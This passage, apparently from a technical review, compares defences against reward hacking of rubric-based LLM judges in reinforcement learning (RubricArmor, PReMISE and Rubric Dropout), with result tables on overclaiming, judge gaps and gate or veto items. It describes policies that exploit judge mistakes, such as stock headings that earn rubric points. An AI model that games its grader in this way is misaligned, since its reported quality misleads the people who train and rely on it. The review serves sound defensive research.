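| Rubrics used in training | Win rate (%) | Win rate adjusted for length (%) |
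|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.7 | 28.9 |
| Original rubrics | 32.9 | 30.2 |
| Best competing method before adjustment | 40.0 | 31.9 |
| RubricArmor | 39.6 | 33.6 |

Adjusting for length puts RubricArmor ahead, which suggests that less of its gain came from longer answers. Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, which seems right. They also cite gains on the hard subset of HealthBench, but this is weaker evidence because that test also scores answers by adding up rubric items. They didn't track how much undeserved credit the judge gave during training.

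The same language model serves as attacker, quality judge, repair model and reviewer. If it doesn't recognize a wrong dose, it won't deliberately use one in an attack, and it won't confirm the flaw if one appears. A different model, GPT-4.1-mini, grades the rubric items and also supplies the reward in training, so the attacks target the same judge that the policy is trained against. However, the repaired rubrics also improved accuracy with five other judges.

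### Leaving items out at random

*Rubric Dropout* leaves the rubric as written but removes a random fraction $f$ of its items from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. The reward is the usual weighted sum over the remaining items, divided by their total weight.

All responses to a prompt in the same step are scored on the same subset of rubric items, so GRPO can still compare them. The next step uses a new subset. This is meant to stop a trick that satisfies one item, such as a stock heading, from earning points at every step.

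The researchers tracked four measures. The first is the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on prompts outside the training data. The second is how far the training judge's score exceeds the stronger judge's. The third, overclaiming, is the share of items that the training judge passes and the stronger judge rejects. The fourth is the ordinary training reward on the full rubric, which would show whether dropout had merely slowed learning. The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600 for Qwen3-8B, in percent.

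| Training | Stronger judge's score | Gap between judges | Overclaiming | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, no dropout | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 98.0 |
| Medicine, 30% dropped | 29.2 | 38.7 | 38.9 | 97.8 |
| Medicine, 50% dropped | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 97.6 |
| Science, no dropout | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 94.8 |
| Science, 30% dropped | 56.8 | 29.9 | 29.8 | 96.3 |
| Science, 50% dropped | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 95.7 |

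In both domains, dropout raised the stronger judge's score and reduced overclaiming, with little change in the training reward. This is direct evidence that dropout reduced exploitation. Neither PReMISE nor RubricArmor provides such evidence for training.

The medical gains could be due to chance, though. The largest was for the 4-billion-parameter policy, which scored 23.2 without dropout and 26.2 with half the items dropped, but a repeat of that dropout run scored only 23.1. The science gains for the 8-billion-parameter policy are larger, at 6 to 7 points, but each comes from a single run.

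Dropout also slows the decline without preventing it. In science, the stronger judge's score without dropout peaked at 67.5 and fell to about 46 by step 600. With half the items dropped, it peaked at 69.8 and fell to about 53. A developer who stopped the run without dropout near its peak would have a better policy than one who trained with dropout to the end. Dropout is most useful when developers can't afford to use the stronger judge to decide when to stop, since it costs 20 times as much per token.

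In medicine, dropping 60% of the items did worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining items no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer. The researchers also tested POW3R, which gives more weight to items on which a group's responses differ. In that comparison, POW3R had the lowest score from the stronger judge (27.0) and the most overclaiming.

Overlapping items weaken dropout. If two items reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups items with similar wording and drops them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the six combinations of domain and model size. The 2.8-point gain is for the 4B medical policy, measured against the weaker of its two ordinary dropout runs. Averaging the two runs of each method reduces that gain to about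 0.9 points.

### Gates and vetoes that sometimes disappear

Random dropping works poorly for an item that must always apply. Suppose the referral in the fever example (item A) gates the whole reward, and a group contains two responses. One satisfies every item except A, and the other satisfies only A and B. When A counts, the response with the referral gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. When dropout removes A, the gate disappears and the advantages reverse, because the response without the referral has more minor advice. If A is dropped half the time, the updates cancel on average and the policy learns no preference for the referral. If A is dropped 30% of the time, the average push towards the referral is 40% of its normal size.

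A veto has the same problem, because a response that recommends aspirin keeps its full reward whenever the aspirin item is dropped. An ordinary deduction works better under dropout, because deductions and credit are removed equally often. *Rubric Dropout* proves that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropping items from a weighted sum multiplies every average advantage by the same factor, $1-f$.

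Heavy weights are affected in another way. The noise that dropout adds to a response's advantage has variance

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of item $k$ and $\delta_k$ is the difference between the response's verdict on that item and the group's average verdict. The paper suggests that this noise slows the learning of tricks that pay off through a single item. But an essential item with a heavy weight would be just as noisy. In the fever rubric, item A has 42% of the positive weight, but it contributes 74% of the variance when a response differs from the group equally on every positive item.

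The obvious solution is never to drop gates, vetoes or essential items. *Rubric Dropout* lists a drop rate of zero for such items among the variants it did not explore. Its experiments used only weighted sums, so they don't show whether the method works for rubrics with gates or vetoes.

### What each method needs

| Method | Extra models needed | When it acts | Evidence from training |
|---|---|---|---|
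| PReMISE repairs | Attacker, verifier and repair model | Before training | None |
| RubricArmor | Attacker, quality judge, repair model and reviewer | Before training | Better benchmark scores, exploitation not measured |
| Rubric Dropout | None, except a stronger judge to measure the effect | During training | Less overclaiming and a slower decline |

The methods address different weaknesses. Dropout can reduce the reward a policy gains from exploiting a judge's mistake on one item, but it can't add a missing item. If no item forbids invented facts about infant immunity, no subset of the rubric will either. RubricArmor can add that item, but the policy may later find a response that the judge misgrades on it. The runs by Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that replacing a weak training judge would reduce such mistakes more directly.

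Nobody seems to have combined repair with dropout, and short rubrics would limit the combination. RubricArmor's rubrics average fewer than five items on JudgeBench, compared with about 30 for the medical rubrics in the dropout experiments. Dropout always keeps at least three items, so it could remove only one or two of RubricArmor's. Each item in a short rubric is also more likely to cover something no other item does, so dropping one can reopen the gap that a repair has just closed.
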